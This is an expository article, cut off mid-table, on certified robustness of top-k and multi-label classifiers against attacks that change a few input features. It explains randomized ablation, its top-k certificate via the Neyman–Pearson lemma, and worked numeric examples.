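# Certified robustness of top-k and label-set predictions when a few input features are changed

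## Top-k lists, label sets and the guarantees made for them

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns labels to an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table. Most research on classifier reliability concerns only the label with the highest score, but many systems return several labels. A *top-k* classifier returns the k labels with the highest scores, and its answer counts as correct if the true label is among them. A *multi-label* classifier handles inputs to which several labels apply and tries to return all of them. Research on certified robustness for these classifiers aims to prove that correct labels stay in the output when someone tampers with part of the input.

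Amazon Rekognition, a cloud image service, offers both kinds of output. According to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page, a customer can cap the number of labels, and the service returns those with the highest confidence. The customer can also set a minimum confidence (55% by default), and the service omits every label below it. For a photograph of a lighthouse, the sea and a rock, the page lists lighthouse at 98.5%, rock at 79.2% and sea at 75.1%. All three labels are correct, so a customer who asks for only one misses the other two.

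Recommender systems and web search also return top-k lists, as Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations*. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) list uses of multi-label classifiers, including traffic recognition in self-driving cars, video surveillance and product identification at shop checkouts. They write the correct answer as a string of zeros and ones, one digit per class, so c classes allow 2^c answers. In practice, most digits are zero. An image in MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, shows on average 2.9 of 80 object types.

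An attacker can lower the right answer's rank within a top-k list or push it off the list. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from photo search on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, where a customer photographs an item and the site lists matching products. A small patch on the item moved the right product to second place in one example and out of the first two in the other. A customer who scrolls through the results will probably still find the product in the first case, but in the second it may be off the screen.

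### Counting changed features

Let an input x have d features: the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. A *sparse change*, also called an ℓ0 change, sets up to r of these features to any values at all. Only their number has a limit. The distance between the original x and the altered x′ is therefore a count,

‖x − x′‖₀ = the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ,

and the attacker may choose any x′ with ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ r. For colour images, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a pixel once, however many of its red, green and blue values differ. Turning a pixel from black to white costs the attacker no more than shifting it by one shade. The more common ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, works the other way: a faint change to every pixel is cheap and a few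 blackened pixels are expensive.

For images, the number of changed pixels is easy to interpret, and an attacker can make such a change physically, for example with a sticker. The case for counting changed features is stronger for tables. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, note that the columns of a table often differ in type and scale. An age in years, a price and a postcode have no common unit, so a sum of their differences means little, but the number of altered columns is still meaningful. Their other example is a network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who takes over one sensor can set that feature to any value but can't change the others, which is a sparse change with r = 1.

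Attacks on text can also be measured by the number of changed features. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies language models, counts the modified tokens, which are the words or word pieces that a model processes. This count suits replaced words better than inserted ones. An extra word near the start shifts every later word by one place, so almost every position differs from the original.

Nobody can check all sparse changes one by one. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose eight of them, before the attacker has picked any values. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the set of reachable images as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of pixels. This set is not convex, so a point halfway between two permitted images may be out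 of bounds. Many verification programs rely on convex regions to run fast, so sparse changes need either special treatment in those programs or a different approach.

A *patch attack* is a sparse change confined to one connected region, such as a square. A proof that covers changes to any r pixels therefore also covers every patch of at most r pixels. This helps little with large patches, since a 10 by 10 square already contains 100 pixels.

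### Proofs and empirical defences

An *empirical* defence is one that has held up against the attacks its designers tried. Levine and Feizi observe that such experiments do not prove security in general, because new attacks keep defeating published defences. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) cites a multi-label example. Melacci and colleagues used knowledge of how classes relate to one another to detect manipulated inputs and make a classifier more robust, then showed that an attack that takes this knowledge into account defeats the defence.

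A *certificate* is a proof, for one particular input, that no attack within a stated limit can break a stated property of the output. It makes no assumption about how the attacker searches. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe two features of certificates that matter for every number in this field. Certificates are *sound*, meaning that if one exists, the property holds for every attack within the limit. They are generally not *complete*, so if the method finds no proof, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may be too weak to show that it is safe.

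In use, the input that arrives may already have been manipulated. If the received image differs from the original in at most r pixels, the original is also within r pixel changes of the received image. A certificate computed on the received image for r changes therefore covers the unseen original, and the certified property holds between the outputs for the two images.

Zargarbashi and colleagues divide certification methods into two families. Verification methods analyse a network layer by layer, so they need full access to the model, and new architectures often require new analysis. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier, but it has to run the model many times for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues take 2,000 runs as typical, and Jia and colleagues used 100,000 per image in their ablation experiments.

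### Smoothing as a vote

Smoothing starts from an ordinary model, the *base classifier*, and builds a second classifier around it:

1. Create many random versions of the input.
2. Run the base classifier on each version and count its answer as a vote.
3. Rank the labels by their votes and return the first k.

The *label probability* of a label is the chance that the base classifier's prediction for a random version of the input includes that label. The *smoothed classifier* returns the k labels with the highest label probabilities. A multi-label base classifier may predict several labels for each version. If it predicts k′ labels, each version contributes k′ votes, and k′ need not equal k.

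The random versions can come from adding Gaussian noise to every pixel, as in *MultiGuard*, which certifies against ℓ2 changes. For sparse changes, the more natural choice is *ablation*, which keeps s randomly chosen features and replaces the others with a symbol for "no information". If s is small and the attacker has changed only a few features, most ablated versions contain none of the changed features, so those versions and their votes are the same before and after the attack.

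If an attack can alter at most 10 of 100 votes, a label with 60 votes keeps at least 50 and a rival with 30 rises to at most 40, however badly the base classifier behaves on the altered versions. For ablation, the limit on the share of votes an attack can alter is the *overlap probability* Δ, the chance that a random ablated input shows at least one changed feature.

The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier is as fragile as before, so an operator who wants the guarantee must return the list ranked by votes instead of the base model's own list. Because the label probabilities are estimated from a sample of votes, the guarantee usually holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty.

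### Four guarantees

"Robust" has an obvious meaning when a classifier returns one label, but it can refer to at least four properties when there are several. Let gₖ(x) be the set of k labels that the smoothed classifier returns for x, and L(x) the set of x's true labels. Each property below must hold for every x′ that differs from x in at most r features.

- **Unchanged top label:** g₁(x′) = g₁(x).
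- **Label retention:** a given label l, usually the true one, stays among the k returned labels, l ∈ gₖ(x′).
- **Unchanged set:** gₖ(x′) = gₖ(x).
- **Guaranteed overlap:** at least q true labels stay in the returned set, |L(x) ∩ gₖ(x′)| ≥ q.

An invented example illustrates how they differ. The photograph again shows a lighthouse, the sea and a rock, but no boat or castle. The smoothed classifier collects 100 votes, one per random version of the photograph, and returns three labels.

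| Attack | Votes afterwards | Lighthouse first? | Lighthouse in top three? | Same three labels? | True labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | lighthouse 40, sea 25, rock 20, boat 10, castle 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 10 votes go from lighthouse to sea | sea 35, lighthouse 30, rock 20, boat 10, castle 5 | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 6 votes go from rock to boat | lighthouse 40, sea 25, boat 16, rock 14, castle 5 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
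| 22 votes go from lighthouse to boat | boat 32, sea 25, rock 20, lighthouse 18, castle 5 | no | no | no | 2 |

Moving ten votes to "sea" changes the top label but not the returned set. Moving six votes to "boat" changes the set but keeps the same top label. After the attack with 22 votes, only a guarantee of q = 2 would still hold.

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the first certificate for label retention, using Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 distance. A label in the top three is also in the top five, so a larger k can only make the guarantee easier to satisfy. When k = 1, it is the ordinary guarantee for a single answer.

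A guarantee that the top-k set stays unchanged can hold for a small k and fail for a larger one. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, give an example with three classes in which a permitted change is too small for the second class to overtake the first but large enough for the third to overtake the second, so the top label is safe but the top two are not. They therefore propose a weaker requirement, that the set stay the same for at least one list length up to a chosen maximum K. This requirement never becomes harder to meet as K grows.

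They also object to retention as a standard for deployed systems, because researchers check it for the true label, which they know for test data but an operator does not know for a new image. The objection is fair, but it limits the result's use more than its validity. The retention theorems hold for any label, so an operator can compute a guarantee for each returned label without knowing which one is right. If all k returned labels are guaranteed to stay in the top k, no other label can enter, and the set is unchanged.

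For inputs with several true labels, checking each label separately gives too weak a guarantee. In the example, an attacker who can move any 22 votes can push out the lighthouse (as shown in the table), the sea (by moving 11 votes to "boat") or the rock (by moving 6), so the count of individually safe labels is zero. But to remove all three at once, the attacker would need three wrong labels to draw level with the lighthouse, which keeps at least 18 votes. Those labels would need 54 votes between them, and they can reach only 37, since they start with 15 and gain at most 22. At least one true label therefore stays, and q = 1 holds. *MultiGuard* makes the same general point about attacks on two labels, and its guarantee of overlap rests on *joint bounds*, which limit the votes of several labels together. When there is one true label, an overlap of q = 1 is the same as label retention.

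### Radius, accuracy and notation

The *certified radius* of an input is the largest r for which the certificate holds. It depends on the input, the property being certified and the proof method. It is a lower bound on the classifier's real tolerance, and a better proof can raise it without any change to the classifier.

*Certified top-k accuracy* at r is the share of test inputs whose true label is proved to stay in the top k under r changes. Jia and colleagues report a certified top-3 accuracy of 69.2% at five pixels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested 500 images, so the proof succeeded for 346. The other 154 include images whose true label was outside the top three before any attack and images for which the method found no proof, so the result does not show that an attacker could succeed on all 154 by changing five pixels.

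For multi-label classifiers, *MultiGuard* divides the guaranteed overlap q by k to get certified precision and by |L(x)| to get certified recall, then averages each over the test images. If q = 1 for the lighthouse photograph, both are one third. When the classifier always returns three labels, an image with only one true label cannot have a precision above one third, even without an attack.

The papers use conflicting letters for these quantities. In most of them, k is the length of the returned list, but in Levine and Feizi it is the number of visible pixels. The table assigns one symbol to each quantity.

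| Symbol | Meaning | Letters used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| d | features in an input | v in Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen; in *MultiGuard*, d is the number of true labels |
| s | features left visible by ablation (the retained count) | k in Levine and Feizi; e in Jia and colleagues on ablation |
| r | features the attacker changes | ρ in Levine and Feizi; t in Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen; d in *CluCERT* |
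| k | labels the smoothed classifier returns | |
| k′ | labels the base classifier names in each vote | |
| q | true labels guaranteed to stay in the returned set | e in *MultiGuard*, under the name "certified intersection size" |

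## Randomized ablation for a single label

Levine and Feizi published the simplest form of ablation in 2019, with a smoothed classifier that returns one label (k = 1). Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran also proposed dropping random pixels as a defence the same year, but gave no proof that it works.

To classify an input x, the method draws a set T of s positions out of d, with every set of that size equally likely, and hides the features at all other positions. In Levine and Feizi's example, the input is a strip of five black-and-white pixels, 0 1 1 0 1, and T contains positions 2, 4 and 5. The ablated input is then (hidden, 1, hidden, 0, 1). Write x[T] for this ablated input and f for the base classifier. The label probability of label i is

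pᵢ(x) = Pr[f(x[T]) = i],

where the only randomness is in the draw of T.

### How far an attack can move a label probability

Let x′ be the input after the attack and D the set of positions at which it differs from x. D has at most r members. A random set T either misses D completely or meets it in at least one position, so each label probability splits into two parts:

pᵢ(x) = Pr[f(x[T]) = i and T misses D] + Pr[f(x[T]) = i and T meets D].

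The same split holds for x′. If T misses D, the retained features have the same values in x and x′, and all the others are hidden in both. The two ablated inputs are then identical, and the base classifier gives them the same label. The first part of the sum is therefore equal for x and x′, and it cancels on subtraction:

pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x) = Pr[f(x′[T]) = i and T meets D] − Pr[f(x[T]) = i and T meets D].

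Both terms on the right lie between zero and Pr[T meets D], so their difference cannot exceed Pr[T meets D] in either direction.

The rest is counting. There are C(d, s) ways to choose T. If D has exactly r members, C(d−r, s) of these choices use only unchanged positions. The chance that T meets D is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d−r, s) / C(d, s),

and it is smaller if the attacker changes fewer than r features. This gives Levine and Feizi's theorem: for every label i, |pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ Δ.

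For example, if one of five features is changed and each ablated input retains two features, four of the ten possible pairs include the changed feature, so Δ = 0.4. In general, when r = 1, Δ is s/d, the fraction of features that each ablated input retains.

The argument requires the symbol for a hidden feature to be the same for every input. If we instead filled hidden pixels with the average colour of the received image, a changed pixel would alter the fill colour even when T did not include that pixel, and the two ablated inputs would differ.

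### The majority condition and the gap condition

Let A be the label with the highest probability, p_A, and let B be the runner-up, with p_B. After the attack, A still has a probability of at least p_A − Δ. If that is more than one half, no other label can have as much, because the probabilities add up to one. This gives a *majority condition*:

p_A − Δ > ½.

The other condition compares A with its closest rival. The attack can raise any other label by at most Δ, so none of them ends above p_B + Δ. The label A therefore stays on top if

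p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ, or equivalently p_A − p_B > 2Δ.

This *gap condition* contains Δ twice because a vote that moves from A to B lowers one total and raises the other.

If the probabilities are known exactly, the gap condition is easier to meet than the majority condition. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the gap is at least 2p_A − 1, which is larger than 2Δ whenever the majority condition holds. The gap condition can also hold when the majority condition does not. For example, with ten classes and Δ = 0.378, the majority condition requires p_A above 0.878, but the gap condition holds for p_A = 0.82 and p_B = 0.05. If the remaining votes are spread evenly over the nine other classes, p_A can be as low as about 0.78.

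Jia and colleagues, who later extended the gap condition to top-k lists, proved that it cannot be improved for a single label without assumptions about the base classifier. (Their version rounds the probabilities to multiples of 1/C(d, s), which makes almost no difference when C(d, s) is large.) In the worst case, every ablated input that shows a changed feature is classified as A before the attack and as B afterwards, so the gap shrinks by exactly 2Δ.

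Levine and Feizi nevertheless used the majority condition in their experiments, because they estimated the probabilities with a procedure from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which adds Gaussian noise instead of hiding pixels. The procedure uses a small sample to pick the likely winner and a larger one to find a lower bound on p_A, then takes one minus that bound as the upper limit for every other label. Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A turns the gap condition into p_A − Δ > 1 − p_A + Δ, which is equivalent to the majority condition. The gap condition helps only if a program bounds all the label probabilities at once, and those bounds get looser as the number of classes grows.

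### Worked numbers for handwritten digits

Levine and Feizi got their best result on MNIST by showing the base classifier s = 45 of the d = 784 pixels, about 6% of the image. For r = 8 changed pixels, the ratio of binomial coefficients reduces to a product of eight fractions:

C(776, 45) / C(784, 45) = 739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622.

Each fraction is the chance that one more changed pixel stays hidden, given that the previous ones did. This gives Δ ≈ 0.378, so the majority condition requires the base classifier to classify more than 87.8% of the ablated images correctly. The attacker can then change up to 37.8% of the votes, and the right digit still has a majority. This guarantee holds for any choice of eight pixels and any values the attacker gives them.

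A ninth changed pixel raises the required share to 91.4%. At twelve, Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. The largest certifiable radius with 45 visible pixels is therefore 11, however good the base classifier is. Gaussian smoothing has no such maximum, since the certified ℓ2 radius in Cohen and colleagues' formula grows without limit as p_A approaches one.

The choice of s involves a trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness. Levine and Feizi measured the accuracies and medians in the table on the MNIST test images, and the other columns follow from the formula for Δ.

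| Visible pixels (s) | Δ at r = 8 | Vote share needed at r = 8 | Largest r with a unanimous vote | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 55.0% | 101 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 0.188 | 68.8% | 26 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 0.378 | 87.8% | 11 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 60 | 0.473 | 97.3% | 8 | 97.8% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.666 | impossible | 5 | 98.8% | 4 |

With five visible pixels, the attacker can barely change the vote, but the classifier gets two digits in three wrong. The classifier almost always recognises the digit when a hundred pixels are visible, but so many ablated images then include a changed pixel that the guarantee covers only five changed pixels. The median guarantee peaks at 8 changed pixels, for both s = 40 and s = 45. Levine and Feizi preferred 45 because its accuracy is slightly higher.

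The *median certified radius* in the last column is the largest r for which at least half of all test images have a certificate for the correct label. Misclassified images count as failures at every r, including zero, so a classifier that is wrong more than half the time has no median. A median of 8 means that the estimated vote share was above 87.8% on at least half of the digits. It was above 91.4% on fewer than half, or the median would have been 9. The median is only a lower bound on robustness, while the attack that Levine and Feizi tried on this classifier had to change 31 pixels in the median case.

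### Representing a hidden pixel

A neural network expects a number for every pixel, and "no information" is not a number. Zero will not do, because in a greyscale image zero already means black. Levine and Feizi's solution is to double the number of colour channels. A pixel of brightness v, between zero and one, becomes the pair (v, 1 − v):

- white is (1, 0),
- black is (0, 1),
- mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5),
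- a hidden pixel is (0, 0).

A pixel's two numbers add up to one for any real shade and to zero for a hidden pixel, so the network can always tell them apart. The differences between a hidden pixel and a real one also add up to the same total for every shade, so the encoding doesn't lead the network to treat "hidden" as a kind of black or white. Colour images get six channels: red, green, blue and the inverse of each. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi first rescaled every channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The hidden symbol is still unique there, but it is no longer equally far from all colours.

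To test how much this encoding matters, Levine and Feizi painted hidden pixels in the average grey of the training images instead. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certified radius from 8 to 7. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point and the median stayed at 7. Their explanation is that the network can still distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones, because the average grey is rarely the colour of a real pixel, especially in MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

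The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on complete images would probably do badly on images with 94% of their pixels missing, and its votes would be too scattered to certify anything. Levine and Feizi therefore trained the base classifier on ablated images, with the same s as in the later vote. To save time, they hid the same pixels in every image of a training batch, choosing a new set for each batch. They used standard networks, with a small convolutional network for MNIST, and ResNet18 and ResNet50 with six input channels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

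On CIFAR-10 with 75 visible pixels, the base classifier was right on 99.3% of ablated training images but on only 74.1% of ablated test images. Surprisingly, it had memorised the training set, although it never saw a complete picture and probably never saw the same ablated picture twice. The larger ResNet50 narrowed the difference slightly. Voting corrects some of these errors, and the smoothed classifier reached 78.3% on the test images. Still, the certificate depends on the vote share for each image, so a base classifier that generalised better would raise the certified radii without any change to the proof.

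### The ImageNet result

On 400 random ImageNet test images of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, Levine and Feizi obtained a median certified radius of 16 pixels with s = 1,000, so each ablated image shows 2% of the picture. At this radius Δ is about 0.275, so the base classifier has to give the right label on more than 77.5% of ablated images.

This median understates the guarantee for correctly classified images. The smoothed classifier was correct on 61% of the images, so a guarantee that covers half of all images has to cover more than four fifths of the correct ones. Among the correct ones alone, the median was 33 pixels, and the formula allows at most 34 at this value of s. So for half of the correctly classified images, the vote was nearly unanimous and the formula's maximum limited the radius.

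Fewer visible pixels raise the ceiling. With s = 500, the ceiling is 69 and the median among correctly classified images rose to 63, but accuracy fell to 52.8% and the median over all images dropped to zero. With s = 2,000, accuracy was 62.5%, but the ceiling is 17 and the median over all images was 11. Using one value of s for every image is therefore a compromise between images that are recognisable from very few pixels and those that are not.

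### Hiding pixels or replacing them

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) worked on sparse changes at the same time but used a different kind of randomness. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, they keep each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with a different value chosen at random. They use no symbol for "hidden", so the base classifier sees a complete image in which some values are real and the rest are noise.

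Lee and colleagues' certificate starts from the worst base classifier that is consistent with the observed vote. Suppose the right label has probability p on noisy versions of x. The worst classifier is correct on the noisy versions with the highest ratio of likelihood under x to likelihood under the attacked input x′, because correct answers on those versions lose the most weight in the attack. Lee and colleagues sort all noisy versions by this ratio, from highest to lowest, mark them as correct until their total probability under x reaches p, and add up the probability of the marked versions under x′. If the sum is above one half, the label is safe. For ImageNet-sized inputs, this calculation took about four days for each radius and retention probability, whereas computing Δ takes r multiplications. The result of the longer calculation can be reused for any model and any image of that size.

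On the median certified radius, ablation did much better:

| Data | Random replacement (Lee and colleagues) | Ablation (Levine and Feizi) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1 colour value | 16 pixels |

The gap on ImageNet is wider than it looks because the units differ. Lee and colleagues count the red, green and blue values of a pixel as three features, so an attacker who changes one pixel can change three features. Their best certified accuracy for three changed features is 33.8%, well short of half the images. The different sampling settings do not explain the gap. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 votes per image and 99.9% confidence, against 10,000 votes and 95% in Levine and Feizi's main experiments, but the ablation medians stayed the same when Levine and Feizi repeated the tests with the stricter settings.

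Tuning may account for a little of the difference on MNIST. Levine and Feizi tried twenty values of s and reported the one with the best median. Lee and colleagues chose a retention probability of 80% to suit the Gaussian certificate they were comparing with their own. They also converted every pixel to black or white first, which does not weaken their guarantee because any change to a pixel then amounts to at most a flip.

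The gap arises mainly because the base classifier can learn more from an ablated picture than from one with randomly replaced values. The two proofs require nearly the same vote share. If a method keeps 10% of the colour values in an ImageNet picture and the attacker changes one value, ablation needs a vote share above 60.0% and random replacement needs one above 59.6%. But with ablation the network can treat every visible value as real, while random replacement turns nine values out of ten into noise and doesn't mark the real ones.

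Levine and Feizi quantify this with the *mutual information* between the randomized image and the original, which is the average number of bits of information that one gives about the other. They set ablation to keep 14,521 of the 150,528 colour values, or 9.6%, so that both methods need the same vote share of 59.6%. Each retained value carries 8 bits, so an ablated image provides 116,168 bits. An image with random replacements provides about 50,590, less than half as much, although it contains slightly more real values on average. The calculation treats all pixel values as equally likely and independent, which Levine and Feizi acknowledge is not true of photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, so a network can sometimes spot a random value by its surroundings, and the true ratio may well be different. Still, the test with average grey also suggests that a filler does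 little harm as long as the network can recognise it as filler.

Random replacement has the theoretical advantage that its certified radius has no ceiling like the one at 11 pixels on MNIST. Any noisy image can arise from either input, so a truly unanimous vote would certify any radius short of the whole image. In practice, a finite sample cannot prove that a vote is unanimous. When Lee and colleagues kept half of the colour values on ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 38.8% at two changed values and zero at three.

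*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines ablation with added noise. It selects random rows of the input, as ablation does, but adds noise to them instead of hiding them. The majority condition only checks whether p_A − Δ exceeds one half. The hierarchical method uses p_A − Δ in a second certificate for the added noise, so the further this value is above one half, the stronger the guarantee can be.

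### Later figures for the same test

The medians of 8 and 16 pixels were the best available in 2019, but other methods have since exceeded the MNIST median. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) lists MNIST medians of 10 pixels for Jia and colleagues' version of ablation, 12 for Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partitions, and 13 for its own classifier, Box-NN. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd report 13 pixels for their method and 10 for ablation.

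Instead of taking votes over random versions of an image, Box-NN stores labelled boxes, each of which gives a permitted range of brightness for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one. So if the nearest box with a different label is m pixels further away than the nearest box overall, the label is safe against any change to fewer than m/2 pixels. This guarantee is exact and needs no sampling. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, Box-NN's median guarantee was 22 pixels, against 16 for Levine and Feizi's method. But Pal and colleagues found it hard to learn good boxes for more complicated images, and they report results only for these two simple collections. Ablation also works on ImageNet because it can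 use any network that can classify images with missing pixels.

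## The ablation guarantee for a top-k list

A label falls off a top-3 list only when at least three other labels rank above it. The attacker has to find enough votes for all three, and each vote can count for only one label. Jia and colleagues used this constraint in an ablation-based certificate that a label stays on the list.

Let l be the label to protect, with label probability p_l on the original input x, and let Δ be the overlap probability for r changed features, as before. Every other label is a *rival*. Take the k strongest rivals and write their label probabilities from weakest to strongest as b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ b_k. The theorem states that l stays in the top k under every change to at most r features if

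p_l − Δ > min over t = 1, …, k of (b₁ + … + b_t + Δ) / t.

The left side is the smallest share of the vote that l can have after the attack. The right side is the highest share that k rivals can all reach at once. For k = 1, the condition becomes p_l − Δ > b₁ + Δ, which is the gap condition for a single label. As r grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so a program can find the certified radius by binary search. The theorem also holds if we replace p_l with a lower bound and the b's with upper bounds, which can be computed from a sample of votes.

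### Ablated inputs before and after an attack

Fix one attacked input x′ that differs from x in exactly r features. Jia and colleagues sort the ablated inputs that x or x′ can produce into three groups:

- *Clean-only* inputs show at least one of the r features with its original value, so they can come only from x.
- *Attacked-only* inputs show at least one of the r features with its new value, so they can come only from x′.
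- *Shared* inputs show none of the r features, so they can come from either.

If the attacker turns the middle pixel of the five-pixel strip 0 1 1 0 1 from 1 to 0, and two pixels are again visible, the original and attacked strips each have ten ablated inputs. Six of these hide the middle pixel, so they are the same for both strips. The other four show the middle pixel, so they differ. For example, the original strip has (hidden, 1, 1, hidden, hidden) where the attacked strip has (hidden, 1, 0, hidden, hidden).

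In general, all ablated versions of an input are equally likely, and a share Δ of them shows a changed feature. This gives the following chances:

| Group | Chance when the input is x | Chance when the input is x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-only | Δ | 0 |
| Shared | 1 − Δ | 1 − Δ |
| Attacked-only | 0 | Δ |

The label probability p_l fixes the total number of clean-only and shared inputs that the base classifier labels l, but not how they are split between the two groups. In the attack, l loses only the votes from the clean-only inputs, so it loses none if all of them are shared.

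### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Jia and colleagues find the worst possible division using a result from the theory of statistical tests. A test is a rule for deciding between two explanations of an observation, such as "noise" and "signal". In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) start from the fact that such a rule can either raise a false alarm or miss a real signal. They compare the choice between these errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, where requiring more votes protects more innocent people but also frees more guilty ones.

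By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the fewest misses for a given rate of false alarms reports a signal for the observations with the highest *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the observation if there is a signal divided by its probability if there is only noise.

In *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), Cosma Shalizi explains the ratio in terms of costs and benefits. The benefit of adding an observation to the "signal" region is the chance of seeing it when there is a signal, and the cost is proportional to the chance of seeing it when there is none. A buyer with a fixed budget would start with the observations that give the most benefit per unit of cost and stop when the budget runs out.

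The certificate considers the worst-case base classifier, which votes for l with probability p_l on ablated versions of x but as rarely as possible on ablated versions of x′. As in Lee and colleagues' certificate, this classifier assigns l first to the inputs with the highest ratio of likelihood under x to likelihood under x′. The ratio is infinite for clean-only inputs, one for shared inputs and zero for attacked-only inputs. The classifier therefore labels all clean-only inputs l, which accounts for Δ of the required p_l, and the remaining p_l − Δ comes from shared inputs. Shared inputs are equally likely under x′, so l keeps a probability of p_l − Δ after the attack. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* describes the worst case in the same way, as a classifier that first assigns the label to inputs that the attacked version cannot produce.

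To prove that no base classifier does worse, let Z be the set of ablated inputs that the opponent labels l, and G the set that the actual base classifier labels l. Write Pr for probabilities under x and Pr′ for probabilities under x′. Every input outside Z is at least as likely under x′ as under x, and every input inside Z is at most as likely. It follows that

Pr′(G) − Pr′(Z)
= Pr′(in G but not Z) − Pr′(in Z but not G)
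≥ Pr(in G but not Z) − Pr(in Z but not G)
= Pr(G) − Pr(Z).

The last line is zero if p_l is exact and at least zero if p_l is a lower bound. So l's share after the attack, Pr′(G), is at least Pr′(Z) = p_l − Δ. The proof of the general lemma is the same, except that the likelihood ratio threshold can differ from one.

A similar argument gives an upper bound on the rivals' votes. Take any t rivals and count a vote for any of them as a vote for the group. In the worst case, all the group's original votes are on shared inputs, where they survive the attack, and the group also gains every attacked-only input, none of which count under x. The group's total after the attack is therefore at most its original total plus Δ, an increase that the t rivals share.

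The calculation is short because the likelihood ratio takes only three values. With the random replacement of pixel values that Lee and colleagues studied, the ratio can take up to (d+1)² values, or about 23 billion for an ImageNet picture with d = 150,528 colour values.

The bound on the group also follows from Levine and Feizi's theorem, although Jia and colleagues write that Levine and Feizi's method does not extend straightforwardly to top-k lists, because it considers each label separately. If we merge the t rivals into one label, the result is still a classifier, so by the theorem the merged label's probability changes by at most Δ. The lemma is more useful for showing what the worst base classifier looks like, which the tightness proof requires.

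### Raising k rivals together

If an attack removes l from the list, there must be k rivals that each have at least as many votes as l. Among any k rivals, the one with the fewest votes after the attack has no more than the average of any t of them. That average is at most (T + Δ)/t, where T is the total number of votes those t rivals had before the attack.

The attacker does best with the k strongest rivals, since they need the least help. The t weakest of these start with a total of b₁ + … + b_t, so the weakest of the k ends with at most (b₁ + … + b_t + Δ)/t. This bound holds for every t from 1 to k, so the smallest of the k bounds also holds, and it is the right side of the theorem.

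The minimum has a physical interpretation. Picture k columns of equal width in a tank, with heights b₁ to b_k, and pour an amount Δ of water over them. The water covers the lowest column first, then reaches the next one and rises more slowly because it has to cover both. If it ends at level τ with t columns under water, the amount of water is

tτ − (b₁ + … + b_t) = Δ,

so τ = (b₁ + … + b_t + Δ)/t. Any other value of t gives a result at least as high. With a smaller t, the same water covers fewer columns. With a larger t, the average includes columns that already stand above the water. The minimum therefore picks out the correct number of submerged columns, and the certificate holds if l's remaining share is above the water level.

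An equivalent test adds up the votes that the k rivals need to tie with l after l loses Δ. Each rival below p_l − Δ needs the difference, and any rival already above it needs none. The certificate holds if the total is more than Δ.

The derivation depends only on the probability Δ that an ablated input shows a changed feature, so it also works for other ways of choosing the hidden features. In the ablation variant covered by *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, each feature (or row of features) is hidden independently with probability h. All r changed features are then hidden with probability hʳ, so Δ = 1 − hʳ. The top-k guarantee still holds with this value in the condition.

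### A worked example

Suppose an image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, each ablated version shows 50 of them, and there are ten labels. Label l has probability 0.40, its three strongest rivals have 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08, and the other six labels have 0.02 each. The table compares l's smallest possible share with the highest share its rivals can reach.

| Changed pixels (r) | Δ | Share l keeps | Strongest rival with all of Δ | Third rival with all of Δ | Joint limit for three rivals |
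|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.345 | 0.175 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.260 | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.185 |
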